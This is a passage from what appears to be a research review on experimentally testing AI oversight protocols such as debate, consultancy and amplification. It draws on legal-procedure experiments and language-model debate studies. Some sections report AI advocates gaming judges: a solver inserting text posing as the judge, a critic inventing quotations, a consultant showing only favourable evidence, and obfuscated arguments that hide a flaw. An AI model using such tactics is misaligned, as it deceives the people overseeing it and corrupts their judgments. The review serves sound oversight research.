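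The judge's verdicts are right 70% of the time, the same as if the judge had acquitted everyone. But the expected squared error of the judge's probabilities falls from 0.21 to 0.15, because the judge can now be certain that the other 40% of defendants are innocent.

An AI consultant commits to a test if it chooses which test suite to run on its own code and then has to publish the outcome. A tester could build this into a designed-signal experiment by letting the consultant pick from a menu of signals with different known error rates. The theory suggests that requiring commitment can hurt the judge. If the consultant's evidence is verifiable and the judge is ideal, unraveling reveals everything even without commitment, so letting the consultant commit to a less informative test only helps the consultant. With cheap talk, commitment helps the judge, who would otherwise learn nothing.

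Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego (2019) tested these opposite predictions in one experiment. The sender publicly chose a rule for sending messages, then saw the truth and could privately revise the rule. The experimenters varied the chance that the original rule would apply, and whether senders could lie or only conceal. People generally responded to commitment in the predicted directions. But verifiable messages conveyed more information than unverifiable ones in cases where the theory predicted no difference, because some senders behaved as if they couldn't commit. This is a reason to use verifiable messages in an oversight protocol even if unverifiable ones would, in theory, work just as well.

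### Who asks the questions

Legal scholars have long disagreed about whether the opposing parties or the judge should control the search for facts. In an adversarial procedure, the parties gather evidence and present it to a largely passive judge, whereas in an inquisitorial one the judge investigates.

Shin (1998), in *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration*, concluded that the adversarial procedure is better even if the arbitrator is, on average, as well informed as the two parties. A simplified case shows where the advantage comes from. Each party is equally likely to be in the right. A plaintiff in the right has proof 80% of the time, and a defendant in the right has proof 40% of the time. If neither produces proof, the arbitrator should rule for the defendant, because a plaintiff in the right would probably have had some. This ruling is wrong only if the plaintiff is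 in the right but has no proof, which happens 10% of the time. An arbitrator who investigates alone and finds the truth 60% of the time, the average of the two parties' rates, must guess otherwise and is wrong 20% of the time.

If both parties had proof 60% of the time, the two procedures would tie at 20%. The advantage here comes entirely from knowing that one side is better informed and treating its silence as evidence against it. People find this same inference about missing evidence hard.

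Kobayashi and Froeb (2000), in *Evidence Production in Adversarial vs. Inquisitorial Regimes*, reached the less one-sided conclusion that neither kind of court is always better. In their model, an adversarial court compares the most favorable piece of evidence from each party, while an inquisitorial court averages a sample. A standard statistical example helps show why the better method varies. Suppose a court has ten noisy measurements and can use either their average or the midpoint between the highest and lowest. If the measurements are spread evenly over a range, the midpoint has less than half the variance of the average. If they follow a bell curve, it has almost twice the variance. The way an experimenter designs the signals therefore partly determines which protocol will win.

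The closest laboratory precedent for an oversight experiment with controlled private information may be *An Experimental Comparison of Adversarial versus Inquisitorial Procedural Regimes* (2000), by Block, Parker, Vyborna and Dusek. They gave participants, mostly university students, a simple legal dispute with a hidden fact that determined which party deserved all the money at stake. Two participants played the parties and tried to win the money. A third played the referee, who earned the most by dividing it correctly. Only the parties could ask questions in the adversarial version, where the referee stayed silent until the decision, and only the referee could ask them in the inquisitorial version.

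When only the party who deserved to lose knew the damaging fact, the inquisitorial procedure revealed it more often than the adversarial procedure and led to more accurate decisions. When the other party started with a clue about the fact, the adversarial procedure did better on both measures. This fits Milgrom and Roberts's theory well, because an opponent can only expose what it knows or has a reason to ask about.

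For debate, this suggests varying how much each debater knows about the other's evidence. A tester could give one debater a signal that nobody else sees, then repeat the experiment after telling the opponent that the signal exists. If debate helps only in the second version, the opponent needs some access to the first debater's information, perhaps through its working notes or a record of its actions.

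*Some Experimental Evidence on Decision Making* (Block and Parker, 2000) used the same data to look at cases where the hidden fact never came out. Referees didn't draw the conclusions from silence that Shin's model requires, and those in the adversarial version were more inclined to split the money equally. The 2004 published version found that inquisitorial referees were also more accurate in these cases.

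The inquisitorial results should not be read as results about consultancy. In both, the judge asks the questions and may have to get an admission from someone who would rather not make it. But the inquisitorial referee could question both parties, whereas a judge in a consultancy hears only one advocate and has no other to compare it with. The consultant can also volunteer arguments. A closer match to the inquisitorial setup would be a debate in which the judge cross-examines both debaters and they can't address each other. It would be easy to add this to a comparison of debate and consultancy, and it would show whether an opponent helps by asking good questions or just by giving the judge a second debater to question.

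### Advocates who have to find their evidence

In the six-signal example the advocates start with all the evidence, but real advocates have to look for it, and how hard they look may depend on how badly they are losing. Lind, Thibaut and Walker (1973), in *Discovery and Presentation of Evidence in Adversary and Nonadversary Proceedings*, tested this with 104 first-year law students acting as lawyers in an assault case. The students had five chances to buy facts, each costing more than the last, and then chose which to pass on to the judge. Partisan lawyers represented one side and expected to earn more if it won. The experimenters told neutral lawyers to help the judge reach a fair and accurate decision. They also controlled whether 25%, 50% or 75% of the facts a lawyer found were favorable.

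Partisan lawyers didn't search harder in general. They did so only when the facts were against them. With 25% of the facts in their favor, partisan lawyers facing a partisan opponent bought 27.5 facts on average, and neutral lawyers facing a neutral opponent bought 19. Lind and colleagues then paired up lawyers to see what the judge would have received:

| Share of discovered facts favoring one party | Share presented, both lawyers neutral | Share presented, both lawyers partisan | Share presented, only that party's lawyer partisan |
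|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | About 25% | About 36% | About 33% |
| 50% | About 50% | About 50% | About 60% |
| 75% | About 75% | About 64% | About 88% |

Opposing partisans therefore made an uneven case look more balanced. When the facts favored one party three to one, those presented to the judge favored that party by less than two to one. The judge received about the same number of different facts under every arrangement, so the partisans changed the mix of evidence without adding to it.

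Lind and colleagues point out that the losing side's extra effort could be useful if the first facts found are unrepresentative, because it would partly correct for them. If the facts are representative, the extra effort makes the better case look weaker than it is. Their experiment can't show which effect would matter more, because nobody judged the case and it had no correct answer. A tester who designs the signals could charge advocates for each draw from a known distribution and calculate how much the extra searching helps or hurts.

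There are other reasons to expect debate to pull judges toward the middle. The limit of three signals had this effect on the judge who simply counted, and Block and Parker's referees tended to split the stake. *Adversarial Decision Making* (2016), a theoretical paper, finds a similar bias when each party offers its own interpretation of shared evidence. A more extreme interpretation is less likely to win but gains the party more if it does, and in equilibrium the decisions favor the party whose interpretation is less likely and more extreme. A tester should therefore look separately at the judge's probabilities when the evidence is lopsided.

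An opponent can also reduce the effect of a judge's existing bias. In 1972, Thibaut, Walker and Lind found that bias created before a trial affected decisions less when two people presented the facts for opposing sides than when one person presented them all. The single presenter was more like a neutral summarizer than a consultant, so this too is only indirect evidence about consultancy.

### Debates with pixels

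*AI safety via debate*, the paper that proposed debate, also included a small test in which debaters couldn't fake evidence. Irving, Christiano and Amodei trained a judge to recognize handwritten digits from a few randomly chosen pixels. Two debaters who could see the whole image argued for different digits by taking turns revealing pixels, which they could choose but not change. With six pixels, the judge's accuracy rose from 59.4% when the pixels were random to 88.9% after a debate. With four, it rose from 48.2% to 85.2%.

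This experiment shows that opponents can select useful evidence. Like the six-signal example, it has genuine signals and a strict limit on how many the judge sees. But beating random pixels doesn't show that an opponent was necessary, because one advocate might have chosen equally good pixels. The judge also treated the debaters' pixels as random because it had trained on random ones.

A follow-up experiment addresses both problems. It divides each image into 36 cells and shows the judge four of them. It uses three sets of images, each in an original version and a version altered to make simple cues useless. In the consultancy, a single agent picks an answer and the four cells that best support it. In the debate, an opponent chooses some of the cells and tries to lower the first agent's score. The agents search for the best moves against the judge, so the experimenters could vary how thoroughly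 the agents searched.

When the judge was trained only on random cells, more capable consultants lowered accuracy by 3.1% to 22.8% across the six sets. Debate stayed about equally accurate. At full strength, it beat consultancy on all six sets, by 4.8% to 22.9%, but it was never more than 2.9% better than a consultant that didn't select its cells. The opponent in debate mostly prevented the damage that a skilled consultant could do to a naive judge.

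The experimenters then trained judges on the cells that each protocol produced, so that the judges could learn how the agents chose them. Overall, debate was now only about as good as consultancy. These are the judges' accuracies on handwritten digits, when the judge saw the cells but not the agent's answer and the opponent simply attacked that answer:

| How the agents chose the four cells | Judge knows who revealed which cell | Judge doesn't know |
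|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 95.8% | – |
| Debate, two cells each in one go | 92.3% | 87.0% |
| Debate, one cell at a time | 85.2% | 73.7% |

For comparison, a judge trained on random cells was correct about 61% of the time when it saw four of them. Consultancy probably did better than debate here because the consultant could use all four cells to support its answer, while the opponent in a debate could use its share to make the answer less clear. The right-hand column shows that the judge relied on knowing who revealed each cell, much as an ideal judge must know who chose each signal.

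Debate also helped a naive judge far more than an ideal one in the six-signal calculation, and it's reassuring that this pattern holds with real images and trained judges. However, the image experiment can't separate communication loss from judgment loss exactly, because nobody can compute the ideal answer from four cells of a picture. A judge trained on the protocol's own evidence is a practical substitute for the transcript posterior, but any weakness in the judge makes the protocol look worse than it is.

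Small changes to the debaters' rewards also had large effects. In one version, the opponent had to name its own answer before either debater revealed any cells, and the reward was the difference between the two answers' scores. When the first debater's answer was strong, the opponent's best choice was to name the same one. Both debaters then got zero whichever cells they revealed, so they had no incentive to reveal informative ones, and the judge's accuracy on digits fell to about 58%. Letting the opponent wait to name its answer until each debater had revealed two cells raised accuracy to 88%. A tester can avoid surprises like this by working out each debater's best strategy before running the experiment.

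### Letting the judge check a few claims

If debate depends on what the judge can check, giving the judge a way to check more claims should help. A recent experiment with language models found that it can do the opposite. The experimenter created page-length descriptions of three fictional worlds and 106 questions about them, each with a correct and an incorrect answer. Two copies of Llama 3.3 70B, a language model with 70 billion parameters, read the description and debated the answers for three rounds. The judge couldn't read the description, but could ask another copy of the model whether the text supported particular claims. This is how often the debater with the wrong answer won:

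| Judge | No checks | 1 check | 2 checks | 5 checks | 20 checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion parameters | 1.9% | 8.8% | 9.4% | 5.3% | 0% |
| 8 billion parameters | 18.6% | 21.4% | 26.1% | 23.0% | Not tested |

The larger judge made over four times as many mistakes with one check as with none. Some of the smaller judge's changes could be due to chance, and the perfect score with 20 checks comes from only 39 debates, compared with 318 for each of the other results.

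About 60% of the larger judge's new mistakes came from misleading answers by the checker. In one case, the judge asked whether the text said that a government had paid a penalty "without dispute". The text said that the government had paid, but not whether there was a dispute. The checker answered "no" instead of saying that the text didn't address the point, which made the honest debater look dishonest. In about 80% of the smaller judge's new mistakes, the judge checked a true but irrelevant claim by the dishonest debater and took the confirmation as a reason to trust the rest of the argument.

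An ideal judge can't do worse on average with an extra check, because it can ignore the result. So the harm here is judgment loss. The larger judge had been right about 98% of the time without checking, odds of about 50 to 1. On average, a single answer from the checker should have reversed its verdict only if that answer was more than 50 times as likely when the verdict was wrong as when it was right. A checker that misreads claims like the one about the penalty is far less reliable than that. But the judge had no information about the checker's error rate, so it's hard to say how much of the harm to attribute to the judge.

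If the tester designed the signals, they could set the checker's error rate, tell the judge that rate, and calculate which claim is most worth checking. The results would then show whether the judge picks the wrong claims to check or gives the checker's answers too much weight.

It might also help to let the advocates choose what the judge checks. *Communication with Partially Verifiable Information* (Burdea, Montero and Sefton, 2020) reports an experiment in which a sender made claims about two things and the receiver could verify only one. When the sender chose which one, receivers were more likely to see the sender's best evidence, and they earned about as much as when they chose for themselves. In a debate, each side could pick one of its own claims and one of its opponent's for the judge to check. An honest debater would have a reason to pick claims that matter, which the smaller judge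 often failed to do. A dishonest debater could still pick something true but irrelevant, so the judge would have to notice that the confirmed claim didn't settle the question.

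## Testing amplification and gaps in reasoning ability

In most of these experiments, the advocate has an advantage because it has seen something the judge hasn't. A future AI system might instead have the same evidence as its overseer but reason about it better, and a protocol that is good at passing on evidence wouldn't necessarily help the overseer judge that system. This is the most serious objection to signal-based tests. Some evidence supports it, since Kenton and colleagues found that debate clearly beat an unaided judge only on tasks with an article hidden from the judge.

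To test for a reasoning gap, the tester needs questions that they can answer but the judge can't, even with all the evidence. The tester can find the answer with a computer, or choose the answer first and build the problem around it.

A test task could use a control panel with 20 hidden switches, each on or off with equal probability. Each clue names some of the switches and says whether an odd or even number of them are on, and each clue has a 10% chance of being wrong. The question is whether switch 7 is on. A program can go through all 1,048,576 possible settings and divide each setting's weight by nine for every clue it contradicts. The full-information posterior is the share of the total weight on settings where switch 7 is on. An advocate who could run code would find it easily, but a person with all the clues and a pencil would be very unlikely to find it.

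Nobody seems to have run an oversight experiment on a puzzle like this. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues created a small gap of the same kind by giving only the advocates a calculator. In debates on coding problems whose solutions are checked by a program, the judges also see everything the debaters see.

An ideal judge can do any calculation, so if the judge being tested sees all the evidence, the communication loss is zero and the whole shortfall counts as judgment loss. This doesn't show whether the protocol helped. For that, it is more useful to compare the judge's error with the error of the same judge working alone on the same evidence. If the ideal squared error is 0.05, and the judge's error is 0.25 alone and 0.15 after a debate, the debate has closed half of the gap between the judge and the ideal.

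### Amplification on tasks that a program can solve

In the original test of amplification, with a hand-written program as the overseer, Christiano and colleagues ran four processes at the same time:

1. The program split a question into subquestions, passed them to the current model and combined the replies.
2. A second model learned to imitate how the program split questions and combined replies.
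3. The imitator split and combined many more questions, with the current model again answering the pieces.
4. The main model trained on the answers that came out.

In one task, the data consist of 64 items and a list showing which item follows each one. The model must find the item reached after a given number of steps, up to 63. The program can look up single steps directly, but its only way to handle longer questions is to halve them. It splits a ten-step question into finding the item after five steps and then the item five steps after that. The model answers at random at first, but it soon learns to answer two-step and three-step questions, because those need only lookups, and these answers then make it possible to answer longer questions.

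| Question | How the program splits it | Times the program had to split a question |
|---|---|---|
| Where do you end up after *k* steps? | Go half the steps, then the other half | 7,000 |
| What is the value of this variable? | Find the two variables that define it, then look up the result | 6,000 |
| What do all the entries matching a pattern add up to? | Fill the first blank with 0, then with 1, and add the two sums | 10,000 |
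| Which label belongs to this point's group? | Find a point on the way to the label, then ask for that point's label | 20,000 |
| How far is it from one point to another? | Find the first point on the route, ask how far it is from there, and add 1 | 24,000 |

The model learned all five tasks. It needed at most modestly more training steps than a model trained directly on the correct answers, and about twice as much computation per question. Direct training took tens of millions of correct examples, which no human expert could provide. If splitting a question is much easier to teach than answering it, as it was here, amplification could be practical where direct training isn't.

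The distance task is the most interesting of the five because the program had no method for finding a route. It asked the model for a first point on the route, then took a second candidate, which was either another suggestion from the model or a random neighbor. It asked the model how far each was from the destination and kept the closer one. The overseer could only compare two candidates, and the model improved by repeatedly training on the one it kept.

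Still, this is a narrow test, because the splits were correct, the lookups were always right, and no copy of the model gained anything from a wrong answer. The experiment shows that a model can learn from answers it helped produce without its answers becoming nonsense, which wasn't obvious beforehand. It didn't test what happens when the overseer splits a question badly or the copies make the same mistakes.

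### Four subquestions, each right 90% of the time

Suppose an overseer wants to know the total cost of a repair and asks separately about parts, labor, transport and disposal. Each answer is right with probability 0.9. If errors are independent and never cancel out, the total is right only when all four answers are, which has probability 0.9⁴, or 0.656. A model that could answer the whole question with 70% accuracy would do better without the split. If each of the four subquestions is also split into four, and each of the 16 resulting answers is right with probability 0.9, the probability that the total is right falls to 0.9¹⁶, or 0.185.

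| Assumption | Probability that the total is right |
|---|---|
| Errors are independent | 0.656 |
| The four answers are always right or wrong together | 0.900 |
| No two of the four answers are ever wrong at once | 0.600 |
| Three copies vote on each subquestion, with independent errors | 0.893 |
| Three copies vote on each subquestion but always agree | 0.656 |
| Errors are independent, but the split misses a necessary cost in 20% of repairs | 0.525 |

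Correlated errors can help when they fall on different subquestions, because fewer totals are wrong, but they can hurt when copies make the same error on one subquestion, because voting can't correct it. Beaumaster and Schrater (2026) prove a general version of this in *Smart Alone, Blind Together*. Suppose two beliefs are each right 80% of the time. If both are necessary, changing their errors from independent to fully shared cuts the failure rate from 36% to 20%. If one is a backup for the other, the same change raises the failure rate from 4% to 20%.

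They also measured how often three copies of a language model all misread the same teammate in cooperative tasks. A single copy was wrong 32% of the time with GPT-5.4-mini and 11% with the more capable Claude Opus 5.5. All three copies were wrong 16% of the time with GPT-5.4-mini and 9% with Claude Opus 5.5, whereas independent errors would have given 3.4% and 0.15%. Better models made fewer mistakes, but all three copies made most of the remaining ones.

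Using a different model as a check may help less than one would hope. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models tend to make the same errors, especially if they are accurate or come from the same developer. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) finds that mistakes become more similar as models become more capable. A tester should therefore measure how often copies fail together instead of multiplying their individual error rates.

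Voting can work extremely well when errors are close to independent. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, had language models solve the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks between pegs, with 20 disks. The shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves, and a program can check every one. They gave each move to a separate call of the model and accepted an answer once it was *k* votes ahead of any other. If a single vote is right with probability *p* and there is only one competing wrong answer, the vote picks the right move with probability

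$$\frac{1}{1 + \left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^k}$$

With an error rate of one in a thousand and no voting, the chance of solving the whole puzzle is effectively zero. If errors are independent, requiring a lead of two votes raises that chance to about 35%, and requiring a lead of three raises it to about 99.9%. Meyerson and colleagues used a lead of three and solved the puzzle without a mistake.

Even here, some errors were correlated. If all errors were independent, the first two votes should both have been wrong on at most one or two of the million moves, but this happened far more often when the system repaired badly formatted answers. Discarding those answers and unusually long ones reduced the problem, though one move still took 18 rounds of voting. The prompt also told the model which strategy to follow, so the experiment tested whether models could carry out a good split of the task but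 not whether they could find one.

A bad split limits accuracy, however good the answers to the subquestions are. In the last row of the table, perfect answers to all four subquestions would still give the right total in only 80% of repairs. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, probably ran into such a limit. They had GPT-5-mini split questions it was unsure about, answer the subquestions, pass those with confidence below 0.8 to people, and combine the results. This improved people's accuracy by 25 percentage points on questions about long stories, 18 on very hard exam questions and 10 on factual searches. It made no difference on three sets of questions about whether someone was being deceptive. Xu and colleagues suspect that the subquestions were about the topic of the conversation rather than whether the AI was deceiving anyone.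 Each set contributed about 30 questions or fewer, so the exact gains are uncertain.

A wrong final answer would be easier to diagnose on a task with computable subanswers. The tester could replace every subanswer with the correct one. If the final answer was still wrong, the fault would lie in how the overseer split the question or combined the subanswers.

### Choosing the answer first

With 200 switches instead of 20, no program could try every setting, but a tester who set the switches before generating the clues would still know the answer. Planting an answer this way allows tests on problems nobody can solve directly. This is as close as a tester can come to supervising a system that is better than every human at the task.

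The evidence may not support the planted answer, however. With 20 switches and 30 clues, a wrong setting might easily fit the clues better than the real one, and a judge who preferred it would be reasoning well. With 100 clues, the real setting contradicts about 10 and a typical wrong one about 50, so the evidence almost certainly identifies the real setting. A tester can therefore supply enough clues to make the planted answer match the ideal one. This is much harder when the task is written in ordinary language. Someone who picks a culprit and has a model write a detective story knows who did it, but can't calculate how strongly the story points to that person.

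The advocate also has to be able to solve the problem. Suppose the tester multiplies two large prime numbers and asks for the last digit of the smaller one. If the product is too large for the advocate to factor, the tester has to tell it the factors, and the advocate's advantage is again extra information. A reasoning gap requires a number small enough for the advocate to factor but too large for the judge. The tester would need to check both conditions before the experiment, and again whenever a stronger model takes either role.

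### Large networks of claims

Real arguments have many claims that support or undermine each other. A proposed approach called synthetic scalable oversight represents these as a factor graph, a network that records how strongly each claim bears on others. A computer can work out how likely any claim is, given whichever other claims the judge has heard. (Exact calculation is fast if the links form a tree, but it can become very slow in a large network with many loops.)

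Suppose a judge starts with even odds that a machine is faulty. One claim would multiply those odds by 9, and another would divide them by 18. If the judge hears only the first claim, they put the probability of a fault at 0.90, but if they hear both, they put it at 0.33. In a network with thousands of claims, a debate can mention only a few. The proposal defines the right answer as what the judge would conclude after hearing every claim in the network, and scores a debate by how close the judge's conclusion comes to that answer.

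Under this definition, the judge never misjudges a link between claims. In the terms used for the six signals, judgment loss is zero by construction, so all the loss is communication loss. If a real judge would be too impressed by the first claim, the network's right answer includes that error. Such a test could show whether debaters bring up the claims that matter, but not whether the judge understands them.

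So far, its developers have run this approach only on a model of mathematicians working together. Each statement is true or false, and links between statements show how much proving one would help prove another. The agents are tiny neural networks that don't use language. They choose which statements to try to prove, which new ones to conjecture and what to publish, and a program decides whether each attempt succeeds. The networks together have fewer than 10,000 parameters, so dozens of full training runs take minutes on eight graphics processors.

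Because training takes little compute, the developers could search automatically through about 4,000 ways of rewarding the agents. Agents proved the target theorems more efficiently under the best one than under three hand-designed schemes: a shared reward for proving a target, a prediction market, and a reward for proving anything. The best scheme is a small neural network, so it is hard to say why it works.

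The debate versions are only proposals. In the simplest version, two debaters who can see the whole network would take turns revealing claims. A more ambitious version would also have the computer search for the rules of the debate. Nobody has yet combined the trained agents with language models in mathematics either.

The results could depend heavily on how realistic the networks of arguments are. Debate might look excellent if arguments form tight clusters and terrible otherwise, and nobody knows what a typical network looks like. Collections of published proofs are a poor guide because they leave out useless theorems and alternative proofs. Before anyone relies on such a test, its ranking of protocols should at least match the ranking from debates in ordinary language.

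### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

Testing on large problems is important because debates can fail in ways that don't show up on small ones. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano describe experiments in which people debated physics questions before human judges. They changed the rules to stop several tricks. For example, to stop a debater from reinterpreting an ambiguous statement later, they let the opponent question a saved copy of that debater who didn't know how the debate had continued. But they found no fix for what they call obfuscated arguments, in which a dishonest debater builds a long argument with a fatal flaw that neither side can locate.

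The dishonest debater picks a related claim that would help their case and would have about a 50% chance of being true even if their answer is wrong. They argue for it, then do the same with many other claims. Some of these claims will be false, but neither debater knows which.

Factoring gives a cleaner example. Fast tests can show whether a large number is prime without finding its factors. Suppose both debaters have run one and know that the number isn't prime. The dishonest debater says it is prime, and splits the argument into claims that it has no factor in this range, none in that range, and so on. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false, but can't say which without factoring the number.

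If such an argument has 1,000 steps and one is false, a judge who checks 20 at random will find the flaw only 2% of the time. An honest argument can look much the same. Barnes and Christiano drew two honest arguments as trees of claims, and each already had about 30 claims with less than half the tree filled in. A judge often had to be at least 99% sure of an individual claim for the honest side to win. The problem also affects amplification, because an overseer who receives hundreds of plausible subanswers can't tell that one is wrong.

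*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that the honest debater may be unable to write out the whole argument for the judge, because the version a human can follow may be far too long, even when the AI's own calculation is short.

A tester could measure this failure by planting the flaw. A tester who makes a number by multiplying two primes knows which range contains a factor, while neither debater does. The tester could then vary the length of the argument to find the length at which judges stop favoring the honest side.

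### What researchers have proved about debate

Mathematical proofs can cover problems of any size without a test set, but only if debaters and judges behave as the model assumes. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) designed a protocol to deal with obfuscated arguments. One debater, the prover, answers the question and splits the argument into subclaims. The other, the estimator, says how likely each subclaim is to be true but doesn't have to find a flaw. The prover then picks a subclaim and says whether its estimated probability is too high, too low or about right. The debaters repeat this process on that subclaim until they reach a claim a human can judge. The prover gains if it names the right direction, and gains more the further off the estimate was.

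Suppose one of ten subclaims is false and neither debater knows which. The estimator can give each a 90% chance of being true. Whichever one the prover picks is probably true, so the estimate is off by only 0.1. If the prover hides the flaw again in the next round, the estimate is off by about 0.01. The prover therefore gains very little by hiding a flaw.

An estimator can also cast a little doubt on every part of a correct argument, so the protocol works only for arguments that can survive this. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call an argument *ρ*-stable if, whenever each subclaim has at most a probability *ε* of being wrong,

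$$P(\text{the conclusion changes}) \le \rho\,\varepsilon$$

This has to hold no matter how the errors are correlated. In the repair example, *ρ* is 4, so with *ε* = 0.1 the total could be wrong up to 40% of the time, which happens when no two errors coincide. An argument with 100 necessary steps has a *ρ* of 100. But if a conclusion needs only a majority of studies and two thirds support it, *ρ* is about 4 regardless of the number of studies, because a quarter of the supporting studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority.

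Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest prover with a stable argument, made of subclaims it can answer, wins against any estimator. They also prove that an estimator with limited extra computation can keep a dishonest prover from winning on average. The bound on this computation includes a factor of $2^{3q}$, where $q$ is the number of subclaims in each split. Going from four subclaims to ten raises this factor from about 4,000 to about a billion, so each split must have few subclaims. An earlier version of the main theorem was wrong because of how it defined stability, and three of the authors later found and corrected the error.

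*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives a simpler protocol for the same kinds of problems. After the first debater splits a claim into subclaims, the second can either win by showing that the argument is too sensitive to small errors or pick a subclaim to challenge. For example, if the first debater says that two thirds of the papers support a claim when most don't, at least a quarter of the papers counted as support must be false examples, so challenging one at random catches the lie at least that often. If the first debater relies on 50 papers out of 99, a single bad paper would overturn the claim, and the second debater can win by pointing this out.

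When the argument has several levels, the second debater must pick a false subclaim at each level to expose the lie. The chance is at least 1/*ρ* per level, or at least 1 in 64 for three levels with *ρ* = 4. Repeating the debate a few hundred times would almost certainly expose the lie, while checking every claim could mean checking 99³, or almost a million. Honesty is the best strategy in this protocol whatever the other debater does, and this guarantee holds for each question rather than only on average.

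Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do substantially better if it treats human judgment as a black box, meaning that it uses people's judgments but no information about how they reach them. Doing better will probably require a more detailed model of the judge, and experiments are a natural way to get one.

An experiment with designed evidence could also test whether stability matters in practice. Suppose every claim splits into nine subclaims. If all nine are necessary, *ρ* is 9. If a majority is enough and six are true, *ρ* is 3. The theory suggests that debate should work much better on the second kind of argument, even though both have the same number of subclaims. No one appears to have tried this with language models or people.

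These proofs mostly concern what good debaters would do once they know how the judge decides. In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) ask whether debaters can learn this from the judge's verdicts. They find cases where opposing debaters never learn to give the right answers, although cooperating debaters would after a fixed number of mistakes.

Occasional errors by the judge can also do disproportionate harm. In ordinary online learning, where a learner sees the correct label after each guess, *k* wrong labels add roughly *k* mistakes in the long run. Lechner and colleagues construct debates that the best learner could master after *d* mistakes with a perfect judge, but *k* wrong verdicts raise the number of mistakes to a multiple of *d* times *k*. The learner's error rate may then stay well above the judge's, however long training lasts. Testers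 can't detect this with fixed advocates. They would have to set the judge's error rate, train the advocates on its verdicts and track how often the advocates' answers are wrong.

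## Incentives, instructions and sample size

The six-signal calculations assume that the judge wants to report an accurate probability and that each advocate wants to win. An experimenter has to give participants those aims, and economists usually do it with money. Smith (1976), in *Experimental economics*, called this induced value. Experimenters can't see what participants care about, so they attach a payment to each outcome to know what it is worth to the participant.

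For pay to influence participants' choices, it has to depend on those choices, and participants have to understand how. The pay also has to outweigh other motives, such as boredom or a dislike of misleading people. A fee for turning up doesn't influence their choices, however large it is, because they get it whatever they do. In the hypothetical parking-lot study, pay did depend on the decision, but using the forecast raised it by only about two cents.

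An advocate in an oversight experiment could earn $5 times the judge's final probability for the advocate's answer. If advocates keep showing signals that hurt their own side, something other than the money is probably motivating them. If judges report similar probabilities after strong and weak evidence, they may not think accuracy is worth the effort. Doubling the pay for a few participants is a simple check, because a change in their behavior would suggest that the original pay was too low.

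Smith (2002), in *Method in Experiment*, points out that a test of any theory also tests whether the payoffs were adequate, the participants relevant and the instructions clear. Someone who believes in debate could blame a disappointing result on a failure of any of these conditions. That explanation is much weaker if the experimenters checked the conditions separately before looking at the main comparison.

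### What an AI model gets instead of money

Researchers usually give AI advocates a prompt in place of payment. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* instructed its debaters that winning was "the primary objective" and that they must never concede. But nothing happens to a prompted model when it loses, so the prompt works only to the extent that the model acts as if winning matters.

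A training reward is closer to a payment than an instruction is. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a judge voted eight times on whether a solution to a mathematics problem was correct. If six votes went to the solver, the solver received a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25. Training then made higher-reward behavior more common.

In some experiments, such as those in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, the critic decides for itself whether to agree with the proposer, and no training follows. These experiments are a fair test of whether a second opinion helps a judge, but they don't show what an advocate would do if it gained from misleading the judge.

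When a prompt and a training reward conflict, the model seems to follow the reward. One prompt in the mathematics experiment told the critic to confirm correct solutions, and another told it to present the strongest evidence against every solution. The critic often conceded early in training but rarely by the end, when it was equally adversarial under both prompts. In another test, the experimenters told the solver to give wrong answers. Training still brought its peak accuracy to about the usual level, presumably because solving the problem was an easier way to win votes.

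### Why prompted advocates can make a protocol look safer

Most debate experiments use prompted models, but the proposal is to train models on debate. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, trained a small Llama model to argue about stories the judge couldn't read. Training a consultant, which argues without an opponent, increased how often the judge sided with it from 36% to about 50% but didn't make the judge more accurate. Training the debaters raised the judge's accuracy by 4 percentage points.

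Training also changed the advocates' use of quotations in opposite directions under the two protocols. Debaters quoted 96% more words from the story than before training. Consultants quoted about 70% fewer, though this change was barely significant, and nearly all the quotations in their second speeches repeated those in their first. An experiment with only untrained models would have missed this difference between the protocols.

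Training can also produce tactics that an experimenter might never think to prompt for. In the mathematics experiment, a solver with no critic learned to insert comments posing as the judge, and did so in about 90% of its answers by 30% of the way through training. In preliminary runs without a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time. When the experimenters weakened the judge, the critic made up quotations.

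In the six-signal task, a prompted consultant might be too candid to select its evidence and show three signals at random. A judge who simply counts signals would then have an expected squared error of 0.157. If training teaches the consultant to show only favorable signals, the same judge's error about doubles, to 0.318. Because the consultant's best strategy is known, the tester can check how closely the consultant follows it by counting how often it shows an unfavorable signal or leaves out a favorable one it had room for.

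Researchers can approximate training with less compute by having a model write many arguments and keeping the one that most convinces the judge. The research group Arcadia Alignment did this for both sides in 2026, using 50 solutions to each question and 50 critiques of each solution. Selecting solutions raised the proposer's win rate by over 20 percentage points. When there was no critic, it also lowered accuracy on programming problems, a sign that the selected solutions exploited the judge.

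Selecting the critiques as well made no significant difference to the proposer's accuracy, so an ordinary prompted critic may sometimes be enough. But the experiment covered only 28 questions, and the uncertainty was too large to rule out a modest effect. Selection also can't find a tactic that the model never tries, whereas training can build one up gradually. (Nor is it always cheap: with 20 rebuttals to each critique, a question cost about $500.)

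Training doesn't guarantee that advocates will find the strategy that theory predicts. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained models on games between a prover and an estimator, and the models often settled on strategies that were uninformative or exploited weak estimators. The tester should therefore compare even trained advocates with the computed best strategy.

### Paying for an honest probability

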